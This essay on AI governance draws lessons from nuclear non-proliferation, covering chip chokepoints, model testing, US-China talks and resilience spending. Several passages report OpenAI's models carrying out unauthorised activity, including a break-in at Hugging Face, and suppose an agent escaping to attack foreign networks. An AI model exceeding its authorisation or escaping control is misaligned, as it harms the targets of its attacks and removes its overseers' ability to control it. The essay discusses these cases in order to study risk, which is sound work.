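Sagan's best evidence about accidents comes from the United States, whose nuclear forces he studied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He thinks the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had happened at a tense moment or during a Soviet missile test. He also criticises officials for blaming a chip or a tape when the design of the warning system was at fault. If the best-funded nuclear force had such accidents, newcomers can probably have them too, but this doesn't show that newcomers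 have more of them. A country with thousands of warheads on alert has far more opportunities for a disaster than one with sixty in storage.

In March 2022 India, one of the nuclear newcomers, accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan didn't retaliate. India later dismissed three air force officers over the launch.

Statistical studies haven't settled the dispute. Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley found in 2007 that crises were less violent when more of the countries involved had nuclear weapons. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely to go to war with each other, though more likely to clash on a smaller scale. Both results favour Waltz on major war.

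In 2015, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged Rauchhaus's result, which implied that nuclear weapons made war between two states about 2.7 million times less likely. An effect that large is hard to believe from so few cases. Using methods better suited to rare events, they found no significant difference in the likelihood of war. Michael Horowitz found in 2009 that new nuclear states were more likely than older ones to respond with force when another state challenged them. His finding gives Sagan some support and suggests that the danger from each newcomer declines with time.

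Two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so all these studies measure ordinary wars and crises, and they can't show how likely such a war is. Waltz may be right about deliberate wars between governments and Sagan about accidents.

For AI, Sagan's argument seems more useful than Waltz's. Waltz's argument depends on each government knowing who attacked it and being able to destroy the attacker, which would often not be the case if the attacker were a gang with a downloaded model. Sagan's applies to any organisation that runs a dangerous system, including a leading company. OpenAI, for example, missed the significance of its models' unauthorised activity for weeks.

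### When the material stops being scarce

Making a bomb and training a leading AI model both require something scarce. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a model needs compute, most of which the United States and China control (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). According to the Bulletin, the important similarities end there. A power station can run on uranium far below bomb grade, which gives inspectors a clear limit to enforce, but no such clear limit separates civilian AI from military AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the same point in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, using the example of a model that can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

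A larger difference is that copying a model costs almost nothing, while each new bomb needs as much uranium as the first. A. Q. Khan's customers still had years of work to do after buying nuclear technology from him. Someone who downloads a model's weights can start using it the same day, even if a catastrophic attack would still require other things, such as a laboratory.

To illustrate how this changes the task of preventing spread, Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, governments would only need to watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

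International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind of uranium used in bombs, as about enough for one weapon. Suppose the amount needed for a bomb fell tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability. A bomb would then take 25 grams after three years and 25 milligrams after six, about as much uranium-235 as there is in a tonne of ordinary soil.

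Real nuclear technology has moved slightly in this direction. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity as the huge plants that enriched American uranium in the 1940s and are much easier to hide, which is partly why Khan's designs were so valuable. But a bomb still takes kilograms of fissile material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* credits robust controls with limiting the bomb to nine states, and warns of a new contest between technologies that help states build weapons in secret and those that help inspectors find them.

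Toner's comparison applies to fixed levels of capability, not to the frontier. Like a country that needs an enrichment plant, a developer that wants to build the world's best model still needs a large site and a lot of electricity, and has few possible suppliers.

### What the superpowers did about newcomers

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. That didn't happen, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent it despite their rivalry. In 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the following year. After India's 1974 test, they joined other exporters in restricting nuclear sales. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and pressure from several governments helped prevent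 it.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees the agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent for arms control on AI between the United States and China. Dodge and Hochberg think that China would cheat and that nobody could verify its compliance. They would rather the United States and its allies deny chips and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They also cite Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, because some of the technology and training it provided ended up in weapons programmes.

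Their warning about sharing is fair, and it applies to publishing a model's weights at least as much as to treaties. Their claim that inspectors could never verify limits on compute is less convincing, because the export controls they favour also require governments to know where advanced chips are. Limits on what people do with a finished model would be far harder to check.

The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports both sides of the argument over whether states far from the AI frontier matter. The two governments with most of the weapons could agree on rules and press others to follow them, as supporters of an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing hope will happen again. But the superpowers pursued the treaty partly because they thought newcomers were dangerous, even though each had far more warheads than any newcomer could build. They also had selfish reasons,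 such as Moscow's particular fear of a West German bomb.

The two superpowers couldn't have succeeded alone, either. Almost every other country had to give up the option of building a bomb and accept inspections in return for access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear states would work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The superpowers have since neglected their side of the bargain. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a final document. SIPRI's director thinks this will further weaken the treaty's legitimacy. A US–Chinese agreement on AI could run into the same trouble if it restricted everyone else while the two leaders carried on as before.

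The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first nuclear explosion, when only five countries had tested a bomb, so there was still much proliferation to prevent. Open-weight models have been matching the hacking abilities of the leading models within about four to seven months. A similar agreement for AI might keep large chip clusters and unpublished models in few hands, but it could do very little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The nuclear age is also a poor guide to loss of control, because it involved no weapon that might copy itself and act against its owner.

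## How states without frontier AI can still shape its course

Most of the countries that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty work had no nuclear weapons and little prospect of building them. Countries that can't build frontier AI may have similar influence over it. The Netherlands can't train a leading model, for example, but every leading model runs on chips made with Dutch machines. How much a country with this kind of influence could reduce the risk of a catastrophe depends on who can overrule it, how soon its actions would take effect, and whether it would use its influence for safety.

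### Dutch lithography machines

The most advanced chips require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows them to print finer circuits. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* concludes that this monopoly gives the Dutch extraordinary power over the rivalry between the United States and China. A forum post, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to*, makes a similar claim about the European Union.

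Negotiations between 2022 and 2024 tested this power. The United States wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling China its better deep ultraviolet machines, which are one generation older than EUV. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with former senior officials from both governments. The United States held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the American officials interviewed said that fear of Dutch retaliation had restrained them, and several wished they had moved faster.

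The United States can overrule the Netherlands because ASML depends on American technology. Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that an ASML division in San Diego builds the light source for every EUV machine. Under the "foreign direct product rule", Washington can control goods made abroad with American technology, and the Dutch have no equivalent.

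Dylan concludes that a country has real leverage only if the leaders in AI can't easily replace what it supplies, if losing that supply would hurt them more than withholding it would hurt the supplier, and if the supplier could withstand retaliation. ASML clearly meets the first condition but may not meet the other two. But the Dutch never threatened to cut off the United States, so the negotiations don't show what would happen if they did.

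The Dutch had some control over when their export restrictions took effect. After agreeing to restrict sales, they issued licences that let ASML keep shipping machines to China until January 2024, and China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, could take away much of this discretion. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions, after which the US Commerce Department would have to impose its own. The Dutch foreign ministry calls such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

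Withholding new machines would slow AI development only gradually, because chip factories would keep using the ones they have. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who maintain those machines would probably slow it sooner. The Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, but it did so under American pressure and to hold back a rival's chip industry. The ban does not slow developers in the United States.

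### Taiwanese chips and Korean memory

Taiwan could slow both leaders much more quickly. *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* (Low, 2025) notes that Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so if no new chips arrived for a year, the world would end the year with only about 30 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. Stopping Taiwanese exports would have a somewhat smaller effect, because some chips come from elsewhere and others would already be in warehouses. An export halt would delay stronger systems but not the misuse of models already published.

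Taiwan's government can restrict exports, but it relies on American weapons and support against China, so it would struggle to sustain a long dispute with Washington. In September 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's unofficial embassy, and suspended the measure within days. The year before, the United States had ordered TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Neither measure was meant to make AI safer. Taiwan's position may also weaken as TSMC builds more factories in Arizona.

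AI processors also need fast memory chips. They use a type called DRAM, and Korean companies sell more than 70 percent of it. Moon (2026) reports in *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical* that the chairman of SK Group, which includes the memory maker SK hynix, expects demand to far exceed supply through 2027. A Korean embargo could therefore delay new AI chips within months.

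But South Korea's large market share hasn't protected it from American pressure. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that US trade officials cited that share when they proposed considering extra duties of up to 25 percent on Korean products. Washington also hasn't granted the licences SK hynix needs to send more American equipment to its factory in Dalian, China. The company had counted on revenue from Dalian to help pay for two factories in New York, and its subsidiary has dropped that $45 billion plan. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) warns that Washington is burdening the companies whose cooperation it needs.

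An embargo would also hurt South Korea immediately. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) reports a finding by the country's central bank that South Korean chip exports increasingly depend on American technology giants. There is no public case of South Korea withholding memory for the sake of AI safety.

### Data centres in the Gulf

A government can inspect a data centre on its territory, tax it or cut off its electricity. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, compare a country that hosts a lot of compute to a member of the oil exporters' group OPEC. They think even a host with a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that compute offline.

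Companies want speed from a host country more than anything else. In the researchers' financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. The United Arab Emirates builds the fastest of the ten countries they studied, though their estimates don't allow for delays caused by the Iran war.

| Country | Months from project approval to first operation |
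|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

This gives the Emirates something to bargain with, but American companies will run much of the Abu Dhabi campus, and its chips need American export licences. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors also point out that a host country doesn't automatically control the models that companies train there.

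A host government could stop work at a data center within minutes by cutting off its electricity, faster than any restriction on chips would. But unlike oil, a model can be copied, so its owner could run it somewhere else. A host could probably do more for safety by requiring tests before a company trains or runs a powerful model. No Gulf government is publicly known to have required such tests, or to have stopped a training run because it was dangerous.

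### Testing models in Britain

Britain's AISI is the clearest example of a country without frontier AI using its influence for safety. It measures AI models' hacking ability and looks for ways around developers' safeguards. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Such work can reduce risk within days or weeks.

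Britain's AISI can test an open-weight model without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed one before release. The US government could also block testing. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). A similar order without an exception for testers could prevent AISI from testing the models it covers.

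AISI can't block a release either. Its findings reduce risk only if a developer, customer or government acts on them. A published comparison of models might also help an attacker choose which one to download.

### Havens for developers

A country could also weaken an agreement by staying out of it and inviting developers to move there. No country has done this, because no international agreement limits frontier development yet. But Chinese developers have avoided American export controls in a similar way by renting chips abroad, a practice that the licence rule of November 2026 now restricts. A country that imports its chips can therefore offer developers a haven only as long as its suppliers allow it.

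Companies' incentive to move abroad would depend on how strict the agreement was. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre about $178 million, less than 2 percent of its lifetime value. A three-month safety inspection probably wouldn't drive many companies away, but a ban on training their next model might.

A developer could copy a model the size of Kimi K3, which is 2.8 terabytes, in about six hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. Moving tens of thousands of chips would be much harder, and a new data centre takes about two years to build even in the Emirates. A haven would therefore be an immediate danger only if it already had a large data centre with room for the developer.

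Some countries are already reluctant to join only one AI leader's bloc. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Brookings describes a draft letter in which the US State Department says that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan benefits from both American and Chinese investment but that its position is precarious. A country courted by both sides could ask for safety rules in return for its support, though most have more pressing needs, such as investment.

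### Bargaining, building or taking sides

In the AI Frontiers commentary, Anton Leicht says that countries without frontier systems matter greatly for how AI affects people's lives, though he agrees that the leading countries have the most influence over how companies develop it. These countries' weakness is that they depend on others for compute, model weights and access to the best systems. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning*, Leicht and Ball say that middle powers "do not control whether and how AI gets built".

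Leicht suggests that these countries offer a leading company a gigawatt data centre within one to two years in return for equal access to its models, according to 80,000 Hours. He has also proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. That is about $125 billion a year, while Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. If the project succeeded, its members would have a direct say over a frontier developer, but it would also add another developer to the race.

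The Carnegie researchers would rather spread data centres among the United States and other democracies. They argue that democratic hosts would have a say in which safety tests developers must pass, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. They want to change where companies build, not to speed up AI overall, but their main proposals are faster permits and grid connections. These would probably speed up AI as well where electricity is the bottleneck, and so leave less time to make it safe.

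*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy 2026) argues that supplying something the AI leaders need is useful in almost every future it considers. This matters most when AI advances quickly and cheaper models fall far behind the best ones, because access to the best models is then most valuable. The Dutch case suggests that one supplier would struggle to use its leverage alone. *The Future's Not Set* (guywj) proposes that several countries pool their leverage. Washington would find it much harder to replace Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips at the same time, but it could offer one member a separate deal.

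Others expect most countries to need a patron. The British think tank Chatham House considers deliberate alignment with either the United States or China the most coherent route for many middle powers. An essay from the research organisation Forethought recommends that middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to ensure that a superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. It also recommends that they help the United States, with the option of siding with China if Washington denies them access. Caffarra (2026) argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that Leicht's approach would only make Europe more dependent on American companies.

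Most of this advice is about access and prosperity, which can conflict with safety. A government that trades its support for access to the best models has less left to trade for slower development or stricter tests. Threatening to help China could also intensify the race. The Forethought essay does say that middle powers should demand a pause if one country is heading for global dominance, but also that the United States might refuse.

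### What Russia, Iran and North Korea can influence

A defender of the marginality claim can reply that only a few rich countries, nearly all of them American partners, have these forms of influence. Russia, Iran and North Korea make no essential chip equipment, host no large foreign AI data centres and publish no tests that leading developers rely on. They also lack the chips to offer a frontier developer much of a haven.

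States without frontier AI can disrupt the supply of compute by force. Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. South Korea's memory factories are within range of North Korean missiles. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shut down two companies that had supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon, a gas used in lithography lasers, although chipmakers managed with stocks and other suppliers. Such attacks might slow AI development, but they could also start or widen a war, so they are a poor way to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

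These governments have more influence over misuse, because they decide whether to arrest criminals on their own territory. In January 2022, Russia's security service detained 14 suspected members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later. An arrest can stop a group's attacks within days, but the United States can't use an export rule to make Russia arrest hackers. Russia can therefore shelter criminals who use downloaded models, even though it couldn't support a frontier developer.

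The defence is right that hostile states have little influence over how the leaders build stronger systems. But if rich allies do have influence, more than two states can shape the outcome. Iran's lack of chip factories, for instance, doesn't make Taiwan's less important. The claim that only two states can shape the outcome is different from the claim that hostile states far behind are a minor danger, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

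The claim about hostile states is stronger than the claim that only two states can shape the outcome. None of the known AI-assisted attacks of 2026 came close to a catastrophe, and a laboratory in Russia, Iran or North Korea is unlikely to be the first to lose control of a dangerous system. That could change if more dangerous abilities spread before defences improve. The second claim is already false, since Taiwan could slow both leaders within months and British testers have helped to improve a leading company's safeguards. A narrower claim, that Washington can usually overrule its allies in disputes about chips, is more plausible.

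## Where governance effort does the most good

The next million dollars of governance spending can do more good in states far from the frontier, where the risk is smaller, if earlier money has already paid for the best people and the easiest improvements in frontier states. The smaller risk therefore does not by itself justify the marginality claim's recommendation that states far from the frontier receive little governance effort.

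### When the smaller risk should come first

Suppose the leading states account for 8 percentage points of catastrophic risk and all other states for 2. Suppose also that the first million dollars spent on either risk removes 0.1 percent of it, and that this return halves with every $100 million already spent on that risk. If nobody has yet spent anything on the other states, the returns are as follows.

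| Already spent on the leaders' risk | Next $1 million on the leaders | Next $1 million on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.008 points | 0.002 points |
| $100 million | 0.004 points | 0.002 points |
| $200 million | 0.002 points | 0.002 points |
| $300 million | 0.001 points | 0.002 points |

After $200 million, the return on spending to reduce the leaders' risk has fallen to a quarter of its starting value and equals the return on spending to reduce the other states' risk. The next million should then go to the other states, even though the leaders' risk is still more than three times as large.

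The point at which funding should switch from the leaders to the other states depends on how tractable the other states' risk is. If it were half as tractable, the leaders should keep getting the money until their return had fallen to an eighth of its initial level, after $300 million. If it were twice as tractable, the switch should come after $100 million.

Some of the risk from other states is neglected because nobody knows how to reduce it. An American foundation can't easily fund safety research in Tehran or Pyongyang, but it can reduce the same risk by paying to protect the people those governments might attack.

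Returns on governance effort can also increase. A half-negotiated treaty may achieve nothing, so the last year of work on it can be worth more than all the earlier years together. This is a good reason to concentrate effort on the United States and China until they agree on something. But the best use of effort also depends on who is doing the work. Estonia's cybersecurity agency is unlikely to change American or Chinese AI policy, but it can make Estonian hospitals harder to attack.

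### Where the staff and money go now

It is hard to tell whether work on risk from the leading states has passed the point where further effort would do more good elsewhere, because the available figures are broken down by organisation rather than by source of risk.

| Organisation or field | Staff or budget |
|---|---|
| AI safety worldwide, 2025 estimate | About 1,100 full-time workers |
| Britain's AISI | About £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff |
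| The American CAISI | Up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year |
| Support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | Four staff |

The worldwide estimate comes from Stephen McAleese, who counted about 600 technical workers and 500 others. Most of the technical workers seem to study how models behave and how to control them, work that applies mainly to the leaders' systems. So most of the effort probably already focuses on the leaders.

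But the total is tiny for an industry in which five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from five developers, which has strengthened the case for a much larger budget. The returns on safety work at the leading laboratories are unlikely to have fallen by three-quarters already. Work on other states starts from almost nothing, however, so a few tractable projects there could still be the better use of money.

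These figures could soon be out of date. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". It didn't say how much would go to each, or by when.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but agreed on nothing concrete. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the Biden administration.

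Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to try AI talks again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In an interview quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Trump gave a short version of the claim that other states are marginal. He said other nations were in the AI race, "but mostly it is the two of us", and that it was hard to put on guardrails while competing.

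In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one sentence to that part of the talks. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and both governments then published almost identical texts, each only a few sentences long. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side.

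In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met again nine days later, in Shenzhen.

| Meeting in 2026 | Formal announcements | Other statements by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China announces a dialogue, with no matching American statement | Bessent wants a protocol to keep models from "non-state actors" |
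| Washington, September | Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Bessent expects talks on open and closed models; Xi wants both countries to guard against misuse |
| Shenzhen, November | China publishes Xi's call for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI | Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods, and later reports an agreement on military AI |

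According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting that the two governments had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither this agreement nor an exchange of testing methods. It includes only Xi's more general statement that AI should always remain under human control. The two governments may have agreed on more in private, but neither can easily hold the other to a promise that only one of them has described.

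The Americans, at least, wanted to discuss the spread of models to third parties. Bessent raised non-state actors in May, and before the New York talks he told Curi and Caputo (2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*) that he expected to cover "both open and closed weight models". But the September texts don't mention open-weight models, terrorists or other countries. By contrast, the White House announced in May that the two presidents had agreed on denying Iran nuclear weapons and on the goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements didn't confirm either point, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

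After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. That approach does nothing to persuade China's developers to keep such models closed.

### What a two-state deal could achieve

The strongest argument for the US-China AI talks is that the two governments, which have authority over nearly all the relevant companies, could prevent a dangerous ability from spreading. Former officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks would also give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear misuse might be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants third parties to acquire those abilities. Hacking is a more sensitive topic, since the United States accuses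 China of doing it.

The main weakness so far is that neither government is well organised to carry out a deal. Asia Society calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows how to test models but can't stop a company from releasing one. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. In China, several agencies have a claim to the subject, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

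Asia Society expects a working arrangement to take at least one to two years to build. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so they would have time to catch up with today's best closed models and then with several of their successors.

The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an American company's agent escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. OpenAI took weeks to recognise what its own models were doing before the Hugging Face attack, so Washington could not have sent a warning for most of that time. A warning sent only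 to Beijing also wouldn't help targets in other countries, such as a hospital in Manchester.

### Bodies open to every country

The United Nations General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write a yearly summary of the evidence but don't prescribe policies. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a laboratory or restrict a model.

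A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the third summit, in Paris in 2025. By the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, "impact" had replaced "safety" in the event's name.

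The network of AI safety institutes is smaller and more technical. It launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Some of the ten have since tested models together. In late 2025, the network too dropped "safety" from its name.

At their best, international scientific bodies could give every government evidence it trusts. Kenya's health ministry may doubt an American company's claim that a Chinese model is dangerous, particularly if the company sells a rival model, but it might believe a panel that includes African and Chinese scientists. Shared tests would also help countries that can't afford an AI testing institute like Britain's.

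The main weakness is a lack of power, which American opposition makes worse. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members in February 2026. After the September summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). But China wants the UN to have the central role and rules to be based on broad consensus, according to Geopolitechs.

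The United States is open to some coordination. Curi and Caputo report that in June, Trump's officials and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort on global AI standards at a G7 press conference. Technical standards from a US-led group may therefore have better prospects than UN rules, but China would have less reason to adopt them.

### Controls on chips and open release

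Chip controls have a major advantage over treaties because a government can impose them without its rivals' agreement. They make it harder to train new models and to run many copies of existing ones. Limits on open release would do more to reduce misuse. Together, the two measures could give defenders more time to prepare.

The time is limited, however, because falling costs eventually let smaller developers reach the same ability. Chip controls also encourage the countries they restrict to develop replacements. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, but Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own chips. He thought China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne.

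Restricting access to closed models can also backfire. Asia Society suggests that the American order barring foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models may have pushed other countries to consider Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't switch off. The American developer also can't monitor for abuse by customers who make that change.

Controls also get in the way of the talks with China. The US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China had objected strongly to chip controls at the Geneva talks in 2024. Washington might one day offer to relax some controls in return for Chinese limits on open release. This bargain would be difficult because China could use the extra chips straight away, while the United States would have to trust China to keep future models closed.

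### Measures that work whoever the attacker is

Resilience means making attacks and accidents less likely to cause harm and easier to recover from. When Russian hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015, workers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand. Maersk could rebuild its network after the NotPetya cyberattack because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy of some essential data offline. Companies can avoid relying on such luck by deliberately keeping an offline copy.

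This approach is attractive because it doesn't require knowing where the next attack will come from. In the earlier illustration, a hundred actors each had a 0.05 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 4.9 percent. If better defences halved every actor's chance, the total would fall to about 2.5 percent. Eliminating fifty of the actors would have the same effect but would require identifying them first.

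A resilience measure can also be worth buying when it reduces each source of risk by less than targeted work would. Suppose a million dollars spent on it removes 0.05 percent of both the leaders' 8 points and the other states' 2 points. That is half the share that the first million dollars of targeted work removes from a single source, but it applies to all 10 points and so removes 0.005 points. The measure reduces risk more than targeted work on the other states from the start, and more than work on the leaders once that work has received about $70 million.

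Useful measures against biological threats include screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing sewage for new diseases, and stockpiling good masks. These would also help against an accidental leak or a natural pandemic, so a government could justify much of the spending even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon.

The main weakness is that many organisations have to act, and those that pay don't get all the benefit. Changing a default password costs a water company almost nothing, yet hackers still found companies that hadn't done it. Attackers also adapt. In 2025 Microsoft researchers found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past DNA-screening software. The researchers helped improve the software, but it still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work. Members of the main industry group that screens orders make an estimated 80 percent of synthetic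 DNA, so a buyer can try to avoid screening by ordering from a company outside the group.

Resilience depends partly on other countries. A country can protect its own power stations without help, but it can't by itself stop a pathogen made with DNA from a careless supplier abroad.

### Matching the approach to the danger

| Approach | Misuse | Accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | Could delay dangerous releases, but can't affect models already public | An alert channel could prevent a mistaken retaliation | Most useful approach while these two countries lead |
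| Universal bodies | Shared evidence and tests, with no power to enforce | Could collect reports and spread lessons | Little use now, but a long halt would need wide membership |
| Controls on chips and open release | Delay new abilities | Little direct effect | Limit who can train a dangerous system |
| Resilience | Most useful approach once an ability has spread | Most useful approach, especially backups and manual controls | Helps against weaker systems, but perhaps not against a superintelligence |

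Someone who mainly fears loss of control should therefore direct additional effort at the US and Chinese governments, or at AI companies in those countries. Chip controls support this work by slowing anyone who tries to overtake the two leaders during a pause. Resilience still helps somewhat, because the fixes that keep out human hackers would also have made it harder for OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face. But it would be unwise to rely on ordinary security against a system much more capable than the people defending against it.

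The best way to reduce misuse depends on whether the dangerous ability is already public. An agreement could still delay the release of open-weight models as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. For models that are already public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, money should go to defence and to catching criminals, mostly in the countries where the targets and criminals are.

Accidents need the least diplomacy. A backup works just as well after a faulty American update as after stray Russian malware.

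### Whether to include more countries

People who favour a deal between two states often say that there is no time for anything larger, and some arithmetic supports them. If each government has an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a draft and all must accept it, the draft has about a 90 percent chance of success with two governments and a 36 percent chance with twenty.

For example, in July 1963, after years of unsuccessful talks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came into force that October. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries and still hasn't come into force.

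One objection to a small agreement is that it leaves havens. France and China stayed out of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. An AI agreement between the United States and China would leave the same gap for developers who moved abroad and, during a long pause, for mid-tier states. The two could withhold chips from countries outside it, but they would need help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to do this well.

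Legitimacy also matters for enforcement. Other governments would have to report smuggled chips, arrest people who misuse models and refuse to host banned training runs, and they have less reason to do so for rules they had no part in writing. Excluding them also wastes expertise. Britain's AISI has tested both American and Chinese models in detail, yet Britain has no seat in talks that are supposed to compare testing methods.

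A small group of governments may be able to agree quickly on rules that others can join later. Three governments wrote the 1963 treaty but opened it to every country, and more than 100 others joined. The United States and China could likewise agree on limits for the largest training runs first, then bring in the states planning gigawatt data centres before those sites open. This order wouldn't work for DNA screening, because a single careless supplier in any country can make screening elsewhere ineffective, so those talks should include the supplier countries from the start.
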